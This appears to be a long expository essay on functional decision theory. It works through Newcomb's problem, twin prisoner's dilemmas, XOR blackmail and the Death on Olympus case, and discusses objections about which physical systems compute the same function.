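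The other case is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a distant agent whom Salamon calls Clippy. Clippy cannot scan the agent's brain or be physically influenced by it in any other way, but she thinks the same algorithm probably produces both their choices. If she evaluates her options by setting her own make-up in her model, Clippy's choice stays the same, so she defects. Setting the algorithm's output instead changes Clippy's choice along with hers, so she cooperates.

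| The agent sets | Predictor who scans her brain | Distant agent running the same algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Her action | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Her make-up at the time of the scan | Takes one box | Defects |
| Her algorithm's output | Takes one box | Cooperates |

The make-up variable must describe the agent's brain at a particular time. Suppose the scan took place yesterday. The state of her brain today cannot affect that scan, so if she sets today's state, the contents of the box don't change and she takes both boxes. To reach the one-boxing answer, she must set the state of her brain at the time of the scan or earlier. Salamon doesn't specify a time, but her description requires one no later than the scan, because in it the make-up causes the scan's result. An agent who reasons like this is still making a causal intervention, but at an earlier point in the chain. She agrees with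 the causal agent who, before the predictor has studied her, signs a contract to take one box.

Moving the intervention further back in time can sometimes let it change a distant twin's choice too. If both agents are copies of one program, the original program is causally upstream of both, so setting it changes both choices. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent who follows causal decision theory and knows that someone is about to copy her and then pit her against the copy. Before the copying, she would rewrite herself to cooperate. But two agents might come to reason alike without a common origin, and then no event in their physical past explains the similarity.

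### Two calculators and one sum

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this kind of likeness with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Their designs may differ, but if both work, somebody who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. On Earth, one might trace the agreement to a common cause, such as the history of engineering. So they also imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently, and note that the displays would still match.

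A network of purely physical variables can get this wrong. Suppose an observer knows the wiring of both calculators and which keys somebody pressed, but has not worked out 6288 + 1048. She gives 7336 a probability of 0.6 and 7236 a probability of 0.4. In a physical network, each display depends only on its own wiring and keys, which she already knows, so the network treats the displays as independent. The probability that both show 7336 is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the probability that they differ is 0.48. But she knows that two working calculators will show the same answer to the same sum. If she adds a variable for the value of the sum, with an arrow to each display, the probability that they differ falls to zero and the probability that both show 7336 rises to 0.6. An observer who could do all arithmetic instantly would not need the extra variable, because she would already be certain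 of the answer.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) proposed adding variables to causal networks for the abstract outputs of correlated computations, and treating the agent's own decision as one of those outputs. He summarized the idea in a post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, writing that an agent should choose as though she controlled the logical output of an abstract computation.

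Functional decision theorists call the relation between the sum and the displays subjunctive dependence. Two systems that compute the same function both depend subjunctively on that function, because each would behave differently if the function's output were different. Causal dependence is a special case. A scribe who writes down what a calculator in Paris shows depends on it both causally and subjunctively, since she would have written something else if it had shown something else. Mere correlation is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

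Some readers distrust the extra variable. One commenter on Salamon's post compared abstract computations to phlogiston, the substance chemists once used to explain burning. Another wanted to relate the two physical processes directly, as one can compare two similar plants without supposing an ideal plant behind them. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether computations exist as objects in their own right, and say they posit them to simplify the explanation. Choosing a direct link over the variable makes little difference to the probabilities, because the observer still needs a link between the displays that she cannot get from the wiring and the keys alone.

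### The formula for functional decision theory

Once the model contains such variables, the formula looks much like the earlier one for causal decision theory, in which the agent maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x). Yudkowsky and Soares write the new one as

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

The quotation marks, which stand in for underlining in the original, mark the name of a variable in the agent's model. The variable represents the output of the FDT procedure when it runs on the probabilities P, the graph G and the observation x. G must now show what depends on the outputs of functions as well as what depends on physical events. A causal agent conditions on x, whereas for a functional agent x is part of the variable's name, so she sets a different variable if she sees something different. This difference in how the agents treat x doesn't matter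 in Newcomb's problem or the twin case, where she has seen nothing relevant.

The formula for FDT can mention FDT without being circular because the agent needs only a variable that stands for the output, not the output itself, much as a student writes x for the solution of an equation before solving it. The model also refers to itself, because it contains a variable whose name includes the whole model. To explain how this is possible, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, which shows how to construct data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves. An agent can therefore hold a model that refers to the calculation she is performing on it.

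They also explain the contrast with causal decision theory using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. If the word "and" occurs five times on a page, there are five tokens of one type. A causal agent changes one token, her own act here and now, while a functional agent changes the type and therefore every token of it. Soares and Levinstein (2017) use the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action" to summarize this difference in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

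When an agent sets the output of a fixed function, all but one of her hypotheticals suppose something mathematically impossible, because the function has only one output for a given input. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks in *On Functional Decision Theory* why she couldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option, which is at least possible.

### One box, and cooperation with a twin

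In a functional agent's graph of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the output of her decision function to her act and another to the prediction. The prediction also depends on whether the predictor gets it right this time, which happens with probability 0.99. If she sets the output to "one box", her body takes one box and the predictor has probably filled it. If she sets the output to "both boxes", her body takes both and the closed one is probably empty. The two options are worth

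One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

so she takes one box. Conditioning on the act gives the same two figures. Yudkowsky and Soares at one point print $999,000 as the value of one-boxing for an evidential agent, but this is a slip, since the probabilities they use give $990,000.

Taking one box is still better with a much less accurate predictor. If the accuracy is q, one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000. One box is therefore better whenever q is above 0.5005, as long as the accuracy comes from predicting what her decision function outputs.

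Yudkowsky and Soares reply to a common objection: a functional agent who understands herself knows that she takes one box and is therefore 99% sure that the closed box is full, so she should take the other box as well. In her view, the 99% is a belief about the actual world, and she doesn't choose by such beliefs. To evaluate two-boxing, she constructs the hypothetical in which her decision function outputs "both boxes", where the probability that the box is full is only 1%. She thinks it is a mistake to imagine her act changing while the function that produces it, which the predictor also reasoned about, keeps its old output. She reasons this way without believing that a signal travels back in time to the predictor.

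In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both twins' choices depend on one function. Setting its output to "cooperate" makes both cooperate, and the agent gets $1,000,000. Setting it to "defect" makes both defect, and she gets $1,000. Neither hypothetical has one twin defecting while the other cooperates. The agent therefore cooperates, even though she counts only her own money.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an agent can pay $1,000 to enter a voting booth, and she receives $1,000,000 if she and nine others all vote. If the ten know that they all follow FDT, each treats the ten votes as one output, compares gaining $999,000 with gaining nothing, and votes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect ten causal agents to stay at home unless they believe that the others will vote. But a causal agent needs little confidence in the others, since she will vote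 if she sees more than one chance in a thousand that all nine will. The theories therefore differ less sharply here than in the twin case, where a causal agent defects whatever she believes about her twin.

### Replacing every call in a program

The same operation can be carried out without a graph, if the agent describes her situation as a computer program. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* uses A() for the agent's decision procedure and E() for an environment program that contains A() and computes how well things turn out for her. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays each twin 2 and mutual defection 1, and that a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. The environment is then

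E() = payoff(A(), A())

where the first A() produces the agent's choice and the second A() produces her twin's. To evaluate cooperation, she replaces every A() with "cooperate" and gets payoff(cooperate, cooperate) = 2. For defection she gets payoff(defect, defect) = 1.

A causal agent replaces only the first A() and leaves the second as an unknown choice, so she defects, as she did with the dollar payoffs. In this notation, the two theories differ in how many occurrences of A() the agent replaces.

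Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor has a similar form:

E() = money(A(), box(A()))

The inner A() is the predictor's simulation of the agent, and the function "box" returns "full" if the simulated agent takes one box and "empty" otherwise. Replacing both occurrences of A() with the same action gives $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both boxes.

The agent can also handle an imperfect copy if the program encodes how the copy differs from the agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* considers an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The program calls A() for the opponent as well and reverses the result 20% of the time. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent still cooperates. With these payoffs, the agent would defect if the opponent's action matched hers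 less than 75% of the time.

Wei Dai had described an agent of this sort in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that introduced updateless decision theory. Dai's agent cares about what happens in a list of world programs P1, P2, P3 and so on. When it receives an input, it considers each string Y that it might output and estimates how all the programs would run if it did output Y. Dai leaves this estimate to a "mathematical intuition", which assigns probabilities to the possible results, E1 for the first program, E2 for the second and so on. The agent then outputs the string Y* that maximises

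Σ P_Y(E1, E2, E3, …) · U(E1, E2, E3, …)

where P_Y is the probability given the output Y and U is the utility. Dai called the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a temporary placeholder. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for Dai's later version, in which the agent picks a whole mapping from inputs to outputs before it looks at any input.

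In the program version, the agent does not have to draw an arrow to each prediction by hand, because a predictor who simulates her already contains A(). But she still has two difficult tasks. She has to find every A(), including any written in another programming language, and work out what E() would return if A() had an output that it does not in fact have.

### The lesion and the termites

The functional agent changes only what depends on the output of her decision function, so much of the world stays fixed in her hypotheticals. A commenter on Salamon's post gave a test case in which Newcomb's predictor looks at people's foreheads instead of simulating them. A red dot has always marked a mental disorder that makes people answer "one box" to every question, and a blue dot has always marked a healthy brain. The predictor is as accurate as ever, but the prediction depends on the dot. No output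 of the agent's algorithm would change the colour of her dot, so an agent who sets that output takes both boxes.

The smoking lesion is a case of the same kind. The lesion has to enter the graph somewhere to make people smoke, but it can't be upstream of a functional agent's decision, as Soares and Levinstein point out about a similar case. The output of a fixed function on fixed inputs is a mathematical fact, so no lesion can alter it. A lesion can only affect which function a brain runs or what inputs the brain gives it.

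Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give the agent two possible sets of preferences. With the lesion she values smoking at $1,000, and without it she slightly dislikes smoking. She can't tell which set she has. Each set of preferences goes with its own decision function, and the lesion determines which of the two controls her body. Let p be the probability that she has the lesion, and suppose that the function for people without it outputs "refrain". An agent with the lesion sets the output of the function she is in fact running. With the same values as before for avoiding cancer, her options are worth

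Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × $990,000

Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × $990,000

Setting the function's output does not change p, so smoking is worth p × $1,000 more than not smoking, and she smokes. The gain is multiplied by p because this function controls her body only if she has the lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares advise philosophers to drop the smoking case, so their objection to conditioning relies on another case, XOR blackmail ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two"). A householder has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether the rumour is true and writes her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true: the house has no termites and she will pay on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she won't pay. She receives the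 letter, which explains all this.

If she conditions on paying, then given the letter she is certain that there are no termites. If she conditions on refusing, she is certain that there are. So she pays. A causal intervention on paying leaves the termites where they were, because they are upstream of her act. A logical intervention on her response to the letter changes whether the predictor sends it, but it doesn't change the termites either. Let t be the probability of termites once she has read the letter and r the probability before any letter came. The options are worth

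| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Setting the act | −t × $1,000,000 − $1,000 | −t × $1,000,000 |
| Setting the output | −r × $1,000,000 − (1 − r) × $1,000 | −r × $1,000,000 |

Both kinds of intervention favour refusing, but for different reasons. If an agent has termites and refuses to pay, we can ask her what would have happened if she had paid. A causal agent answers that she would still have had the letter and the termites but would have been $1,000 poorer, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. A functional agent answers that the letter would never have come.

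The tickle defence doesn't help the evidential agent here. She may know her own desires perfectly and still pay, because the correlation comes from the predictor's rule for sending letters, not from a hidden desire. A policy of paying can also be expensive. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives the original version of the story, in which the agent is a stock-trading program. The program has a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer demands $100 million. On average, a program that pays loses 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or about $100.2 million, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

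An evidential decision theorist can reply that the letter has already arrived, and that among people who receive such a letter, everyone who pays has a sound house and loses $1,000, while everyone who refuses loses $1,000,000. This is accurate, but it compares two groups whose houses differed before the letters were sent. The case against conditioning therefore looks stronger here than in the smoking problem, at least to anyone who thinks a decision should be judged by what depends on it.

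Sometimes the description of a case doesn't settle what depends on the output. The philosopher Andy Egan imagined a button that kills all psychopaths, and an agent who would like to press it but is confident that only a psychopath would. Soares and Levinstein suggest that being a psychopath may consist in what one would do in various circumstances, in which case whether the agent is a psychopath depends on her algorithm. She then refrains because pressing the button would make her one. But they add that one could also model psychopathy as something like a lesion, which the output doesn't affect. Both models use the same formula and differ only in their arrows.

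### Meeting Death on Olympus

Soares and Levinstein prefer to argue for FDT from cases in the style of Death in Damascus rather than from Newcomb's problem. They write that opinions on Newcomb's problem are too divided for it to be convincing in either direction, and they expect more agreement on the Death in Damascus cases.

With the earlier figures, a functional agent who meets Death in Damascus stays there. If her decision function outputs "stay", Death is waiting in Damascus and she gets nothing. If it outputs "flee", Death is waiting in Aleppo and she has also wasted $1,000. Unlike the causal agent, she doesn't go back and forth as her beliefs about what she will do change. If someone offers her the truly random coin for $1, she can set the output to "buy the coin and follow it". Death can foresee the purchase but not the toss, so this option is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000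 − $1 = $499,499, and she buys the coin that the causal agent turned down.

The causal agent's refusal depends on how causal decision theorists treat unstable choices, and Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of the theory might recommend buying. Death on Olympus is their attempt at a case without that escape. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. As before, Death has predicted where she will be. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501, so dying there leaves her $500 ahead. Her payoffs are

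| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Agent on Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, Olympus pays less than either city, so every standard version of causal decision theory rules it out, whatever the agent believes about Death's location. A causal agent therefore goes to one of the cities, dies there and gets nothing. A functional agent compares only the outcomes in which Death is where she is. These are worth $0 in either city and $500 on Olympus, so she climbs Olympus, as does an evidential agent. Soares and Levinstein mention an unorthodox causal theory, by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, that does not rule out Olympus and also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

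This case has the same logical structure as Newcomb's problem, in that a dominated option does better for those who predictably take it. A philosopher who trusts dominance reasoning in Newcomb's problem has no new reason to give it up. But the case weakens the two-boxer's excuse that one-boxers were already rich before they chose. On a causal reading of the Olympus table, the best available payoff is $1,000 wherever Death is, so the climbers had no larger prize available than the agents who died in the cities with nothing. A causal decision theorist can still say that the climbers were luckier, because when Death is on Olympus even the worst option pays $500.

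### The argument from wealth

The main argument for FDT is that its followers get more of what they want. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* argues that all these theories are attempts to maximise expected utility, so people should adopt whichever does this most effectively, whatever its metaphysics. Functional agents do better than causal agents in Newcomb's problem and against a twin, and unlike evidential agents they don't pay the termite blackmailer. They would also refuse to buy from the seller whose boxes cost causal agents money. Yudkowsky and Soares add that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange to have to hide textbooks on the correct theory from her in case they persuaded her and she did worse.

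The standard reply from causal decision theorists, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from James Joyce, is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. The agent can't change what is in the box, any more than a smoker can give herself the lesion by smoking, and she shouldn't be faulted for being in a situation that puts people with rational dispositions at a disadvantage. The wish for one's daughter is compatible with this reply. A causal agent who would sign the early contract agrees that a disposition to one-box earns more money, but she denies that this makes one-boxing the right choice afterwards. Joyce and Simon Burgess therefore accept that an agent may rationally plan one thing and then rationally do another. Yudkowsky and Soares find it hard to call a method rational if, by its own standards, its users should abandon it for future predictions.

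They grant that a problem can reward a bad theory. Their example is alphabetical decision theory, which tells an agent to take the action that comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do well if a predictor paid everyone who used it and fined everyone else. They call such problems unfair because the predictor pays people for how they choose. In a fair problem, the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason.

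The distinction between fair and unfair problems is useful but unfinished. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game in which an agent loses if she makes the same choice as a copy of one particular FDT agent. The rule depends only on behaviour, yet that FDT agent always loses while others may win. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to restate the game so that it puts all agents on equal terms. They offer no formal definition of fairness, so their claim that FDT does best in all fair problems rests on the examples they have tried. A causal decision theorist can also accept that Newcomb's problem is fair in their sense without changing her mind, because she thinks she controls her own action but not a prediction made yesterday.

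Average wealth also depends on which people one counts. In XOR blackmail, refusers are richer on average than payers among all householders, but payers are richer among those holding a letter. Soares and Levinstein set average wealth aside in Murder Lesion, a case from Joyce in which an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population has a lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and all of them miss, which is worth −30. One in ten people without it shoot, and all of them hit, which is worth 10. Not shooting is worth 0.

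Two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so people who shoot average about −16.7, while those who abstain average 0. Soares and Levinstein still conclude that FDT recommends shooting in the version of the case they work out. In that version, the correlation arises because some people's brains shoot or abstain automatically, whatever FDT recommends. When the agent's decision function does have control, the chance of the lesion is the original 20%, and shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. They write that if shooters are poorer on average, this is due only to factors outside FDT's control, which is much how a two-boxer explains her empty box. So the defenders of FDT judge a choice only by the part of people's wealth that depends on the output of the decision function, rather than by the average wealth of those who make the choice. Causal decision theorists similarly count only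 the part that depends on the act.

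## Deciding what counts as the same computation

When a functional agent sets the output of her decision function, she has to change every system that depends on that output and leave everything else alone. The cases so far specified which systems those were. The other prisoner was a twin, and Newcomb's predictor tracked the agent's decision. Outside such cases, she will meet relatives, strangers' programs and people who are good at guessing, and she has to decide which of them depend on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems depend on the same function when both compute it. How widely that rule applies depends on how alike two systems must be to compute the same function.

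### Copies, translations and different designs

All the proposals count identical code running on identical input as the same computation. Soares and Levinstein write that all instances of the agent's function "counterfactually co-vary" in her hypotheticals, and she doesn't need to know which instance she is. According to *Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022), if an algorithm runs in many places, there is no further fact about which instance is really you. On that view, the agent settles what the algorithm does wherever it runs, without having to act on distant copies.

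Identical input is less common than it may seem, because the FDT formula includes what the agent observes in the name of the variable she sets. If she sits in a red room and her twin in a blue one, the formula read literally gives them two different variables. A commenter on LessWrong shows how an agent could still infer that her twin's choice matches hers. In the example, her program is written in C, and her twin's is in an invented language that is C with capital and small letters swapped. She assumes that FDT cooperates in her situation and considers the steps of the calculation that lead to that choice. The steps remain valid if she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout, so FDT also cooperates in a blue room when the twin is in a red one. Translating a program between the two languages never changes its behaviour, so her twin cooperates as well. The same proof works for defection, so the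 only possible outcomes are that both cooperate or both defect. The proof requires a program that treats the colours alike, so it would fail if the program had a special rule about red rooms.

Programs with different code can also give the same output on every input. Yudkowsky and Soares vary such programs together, since a mathematical function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), which proposes a variant of FDT with no general definition of when two computations are the same, gives the examples of two sorting methods and two chess engines that always choose the same move. An agent who evaluates her options by replacing every A() in a program must first recognise such equivalences.

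No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. People often prove particular programs equivalent, though, so a commenter on *Decision theory* went too far in concluding that the question is "effectively meaningless" because one will never know the answer. Still, an agent may have a twin that runs an equivalent program and be unable to find out.

### Agreement on a single input

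Suppose the other player's program gives the same output as the agent's on the present input but differs on other inputs. The agent can't tell from this match alone whether to vary the other program's output along with her own. For example, a program that always prints "cooperate" matches any agent who cooperates. If she assumed its output would change with hers, she would expect $1,000 from defecting, when she would actually get $1,001,000.

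Other partial matches do seem to matter. *Pragmatic FDT* mentions two negotiators from the same culture who respond to a low offer in the same way and may have nothing else in common. Its agent varies the other negotiator's response, because the match covers the decision at hand. If their shared way of handling low offers had led to a different answer, both negotiators would have given it, whereas the printing program would have printed the same word whatever the reasoning led to. To tell these cases apart, the agent has to look inside the other system or compare its behaviour with her own on many inputs. If the other system's workings are hidden, *Pragmatic FDT* recommends searching for inputs on which the two systems behave differently and, if an honest search finds none, provisionally treating the systems as the same.

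The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), presents a paradox about when two agents run the same algorithm. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who was psychologically identical to her at every moment before it, and who then defects. If she defects too, they ran the same algorithm, so she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, they ran different algorithms, so she should have defected.

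This loop arises only if her choice helps determine whether the algorithms were the same. On Yudkowsky and Soares's criterion, it can't do so for deterministic systems, because two systems that compute the same function on the same input must give the same output. The facts before the choice therefore already determine whether the algorithms are the same. Systems with some randomness may share the function that sets the odds and still choose differently by chance. Bentham's Bulldog anticipates part of this answer and asks what the agent has most reason to do, given that the other player has in fact defected. A functional agent replies that in the hypothetical where she cooperates, the other player didn't defect. Many people will find that reply strange, but she already reasons the same way about the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

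### A predictor's model and a predictor's rule of thumb

A predictor will rarely run the agent's whole program. Yudkowsky and Soares allow it to use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and they say the agent has a "twin" inside the predictor's mind. If the model is imperfect, as with the 99% accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem, the prediction still depends on the agent's decision, but less strongly.

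William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that most ways of predicting people involve nothing like running their algorithm. A predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or by how the agent acted before. She might also have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that the agent will struggle not to pick the box up. Such methods can create a Newcomb problem because the predictor only needs to beat chance. MacAskill argues that if FDT agents treat only real models of themselves as varying with their decision, they will take both boxes in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of taking one box was supposed to motivate the theory.

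Nationality, in his examples, is a statistical sign like the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and the pragmatic variant both hold such signs fixed, because no output of the agent's function changes where she was born. *Pragmatic FDT* adds that a Scot who takes one box from this predictor is making a mistake, and that Scots who realize this will be predicted to take one box and will get the contents of both. This advantage can't last, because once Scots and English all take two boxes, nationality predicts nothing, and a predictor who checks her results will stop using it.

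A prediction based on the agent's past behaviour, by contrast, can depend on her decision function even if the predictor never modelled her reasoning. Suppose that she has played a hundred times, and the predictor expects one box if she took one box in most of those rounds. If she used the same decision function each time, and that function treats the rounds alike, then her earlier choices were outputs of it too. When she sets its output to "one box", the earlier choices change, and the prediction changes with them, so she takes one box. The case of the green paint depends on how the colour affects her choice. If she weighs the colour when she deliberates, then the predictor has a crude model of how her function responds to an input. If the colour determines her choice regardless of her deliberation, it resembles the lesion.

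MacAskill reports a suggestion by Abram Demski, who works on theories of this family, that functional decision theorists could accept two-boxing in the purely statistical cases. MacAskill answers that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation or used some other method. His answer is fair when applied to people who take one box because one-boxers get rich, and they have a good reason to prefer EDT. But someone who takes one box and also smokes in the lesion problem was already relying on a difference between predictors and lesions.

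### A player who may or may not be a twin

In *Decision theory*, the agent cooperates with a distant stranger if she thinks it "sufficiently likely" that the same algorithm produces both their choices. We can calculate how likely that has to be from the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma.

Let q be the probability that the other player runs the same computation as the agent. With probability 1 − q the other player is unrelated to her and cooperates with some fixed probability r, whatever her function outputs. Her options are then worth

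Cooperate: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × r × $1,000,000

Defect: q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × (r × $1,001,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000)

The second line simplifies to $1,000 + (1 − q) × r × $1,000,000. Subtracting it from the first gives

Cooperate − defect = $1,000,000 × q − $1,000

The agent doesn't need to know r, because an unrelated player's cooperation is worth a million dollars to her whether she cooperates or defects. Cooperating is better when q exceeds 0.001. Its advantage is $9,000 at q = 0.01 and $499,000 at q = 0.5.

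The threshold is this low because the stakes are so lopsided. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the program version of the dilemma, the difference is 2q − 1, so the agent must be more than half sure that she faces a twin to cooperate. If an unrelated player tosses a coin, the two players' choices match with probability q + (1 − q)/2. When q is one half, this is 0.75, which agrees with the earlier result for an imperfect copy. With the dollar payoffs, q = 0.001 gives a matching rate of 0.5005, the accuracy above which a functional agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

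One commenter on *Decision theory* argued for defecting against real people because they probably aren't calculating with anything like timeless decision theory. The commenter's reasoning was that most people who studied the dilemma at college learned that they should defect, and those who cooperate on instinct are following a code of honour, which is a different algorithm. This is a sensible reason to think q is small, but at a thousand to one, the agent would still cooperate unless she were more than 99.9% sure that she isn't facing a twin.

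She should be wary of cooperating based on a tiny q, because the calculation leaves out players who do the opposite of what she does. If s is the probability of meeting one, the expected advantage of cooperating becomes $1,000,000 × (q − s) − $1,000. With q at 0.002 and s at 0.0015, defecting is better by $500. Against a near-total stranger, she needs some reason to think that the other player is more likely to be someone who does the same as she does than someone who does the opposite.

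The calculation also treats similarity as all or nothing. The other player is either a full twin, whose choice always matches, or an unrelated player whose choice never responds. A sibling or a former student is probably neither. To include them, let c₁ be the probability that the other player cooperates in the hypothetical where the agent's function outputs "cooperate", and c₂ the probability in the hypothetical where it outputs "defect". Then

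Cooperate − defect = $1,000,000 × (c₁ − c₂) − $1,000

In the earlier calculation, c₁ − c₂ was q. For a partly similar player, the agent has to find c₁ − c₂ some other way, and the FDT formula doesn't provide one.

### Measuring partial similarity

If an agent imagines her own function having a different output, does the output of a similar agent's function change too? Bentham's Bulldog raises this question with examples such as a brother, an almost exact copy, and two successive versions of an AI model.

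An obvious method is to use conditional probabilities. The agent asks how likely her brother is to cooperate if she learns that her algorithm cooperates, and if she learns that it defects. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this turns FDT into a kind of EDT. Suppose a predictor checks for a gene that makes people take two boxes. Learning that her algorithm takes one box would make the agent more confident that she lacks the gene and that the box is full, so she takes one box, although FDT was supposed to recommend taking two.

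Applying the method only to other algorithms would exclude genes, but the same problem can arise with algorithms. Suppose an algorithm checks people for a lesion, damages the health of those who have it, and makes them more likely to smoke. The agent's output is then evidence about another algorithm's output, so she refrains from smoking, just as an evidential agent does. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT needs a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on how well the decisions correlate or on irrelevant similarities such as telling similar jokes, and doubts that one exists.

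The commenter who supplied the proof about the coloured rooms offers a simpler test, that two programs are the same for this purpose if knowing one's output helps in working out the other's. This test would also cover the lesion, because knowing that somebody smokes helps in working out whether she has it. Requiring a proof of the connection excludes lesions, but an agent can seldom prove anything of the kind about her brother. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* uses the name "Self-FDT" for the theory that remains if nobody solves the problem of similarity, in which agents reliably cooperate only with exact copies of their source code.

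Game theorists have had more success by giving the players more information. As *Pragmatic FDT* recounts, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. At first, the programs cooperated only if they were identical. Barasz and colleagues (2014) then built programs that cooperate even when their code differs. Both results assume that the players can read each other's code, which the twins in their separate rooms can't do.

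Functional decision theorists might also rescue the conditional method by applying it only after the agent has taken into account everything she knows about her own program. The gene worked by influencing which program she has, so it can give her no further evidence about that program's output. A related program still can, as long as she hasn't finished running either of them. The observer of the two calculators, who knew all the wiring, was in the same position. The method then excludes the lesion and the algorithm that checks for it, but still includes the brother. This seems the most promising answer to Bentham's Bulldog, but it requires the agent to know her own decision procedure in some detail, which few people do, and to assign probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations.

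### Minus signs, rocks and the US economy

Everything so far assumes that there is a fact about which function a physical system computes, which MacAskill denies. He imagines a foreign calculator like ours, except that its outputs have a minus sign where ours have none and no minus sign where ours have one. The machine computes the negative of each sum if its makers use the minus sign as we do, but does ordinary addition if they use it to mark positive numbers. MacAskill holds that the two calculators are just physical processes, and that which algorithm they run depends on how someone chooses to interpret them. On his view, the same is true of a predictor's simulation, so FDT would recommend taking one box under one interpretation of its symbols and two boxes under another.

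*Pragmatic FDT* answers that the two calculators are the same for any purpose the agent has. It counts two functions f and g as equivalent, or isomorphic, if some reversible relabelling φ of inputs and outputs gives

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for the inputs x that matter. For the calculators, φ leaves the keys alone and flips the sign of the result, so 7336 on one goes with −7336 on the other. Newcomb's problem can be treated in the same way. Suppose that the predictor's machine prints a minus sign when the simulated agent takes one box, and that the predictor fills the box when she sees a minus sign. If the agent sets her output to "one box", she can infer the minus sign and then the full box. She needs to know what the mark leads the predictor to do, and it makes no difference what the mark means. So the example of the minus signs fails to make FDT's advice indeterminate.

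MacAskill raises a second problem, which relabelling makes worse. On most accounts of physical computation, a system runs an algorithm if its physical states can be mapped onto the algorithm's states. A great many such mappings exist, so some part of the US economy might happen to run the agent's decision function. She would then have to imagine the economy changing whenever she imagined choosing differently.

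The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states. For example, a machine might pass through the states A, B, A, B, and a rock might pass through four slightly different physical states, s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, over four minutes. If "A" is defined as "s₁ or s₃" and "B" as "s₂ or s₄", the rock also passes through A, B, A, B. A similar definition exists for any other sequence of states, so the rock can be said to run any such machine. If that were enough to count as computing the agent's decision function, she would have to vary every rock in her model when evaluating an action.

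David Chalmers replied in 1996, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. A system implements a machine only if it would also have made the right transitions from states it never entered. Chalmers found that this condition was too weak by itself, because an object containing something like a clock and a dial can meet it for any machine that takes no input. He therefore required the machine's states to have parts, each matched to a separate part of the physical system, with the physical parts affecting one another as the machine's rules specify. A rock lacks the organisation needed to implement a complicated program, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the US economy had the organisation needed to implement somebody's decision procedure.

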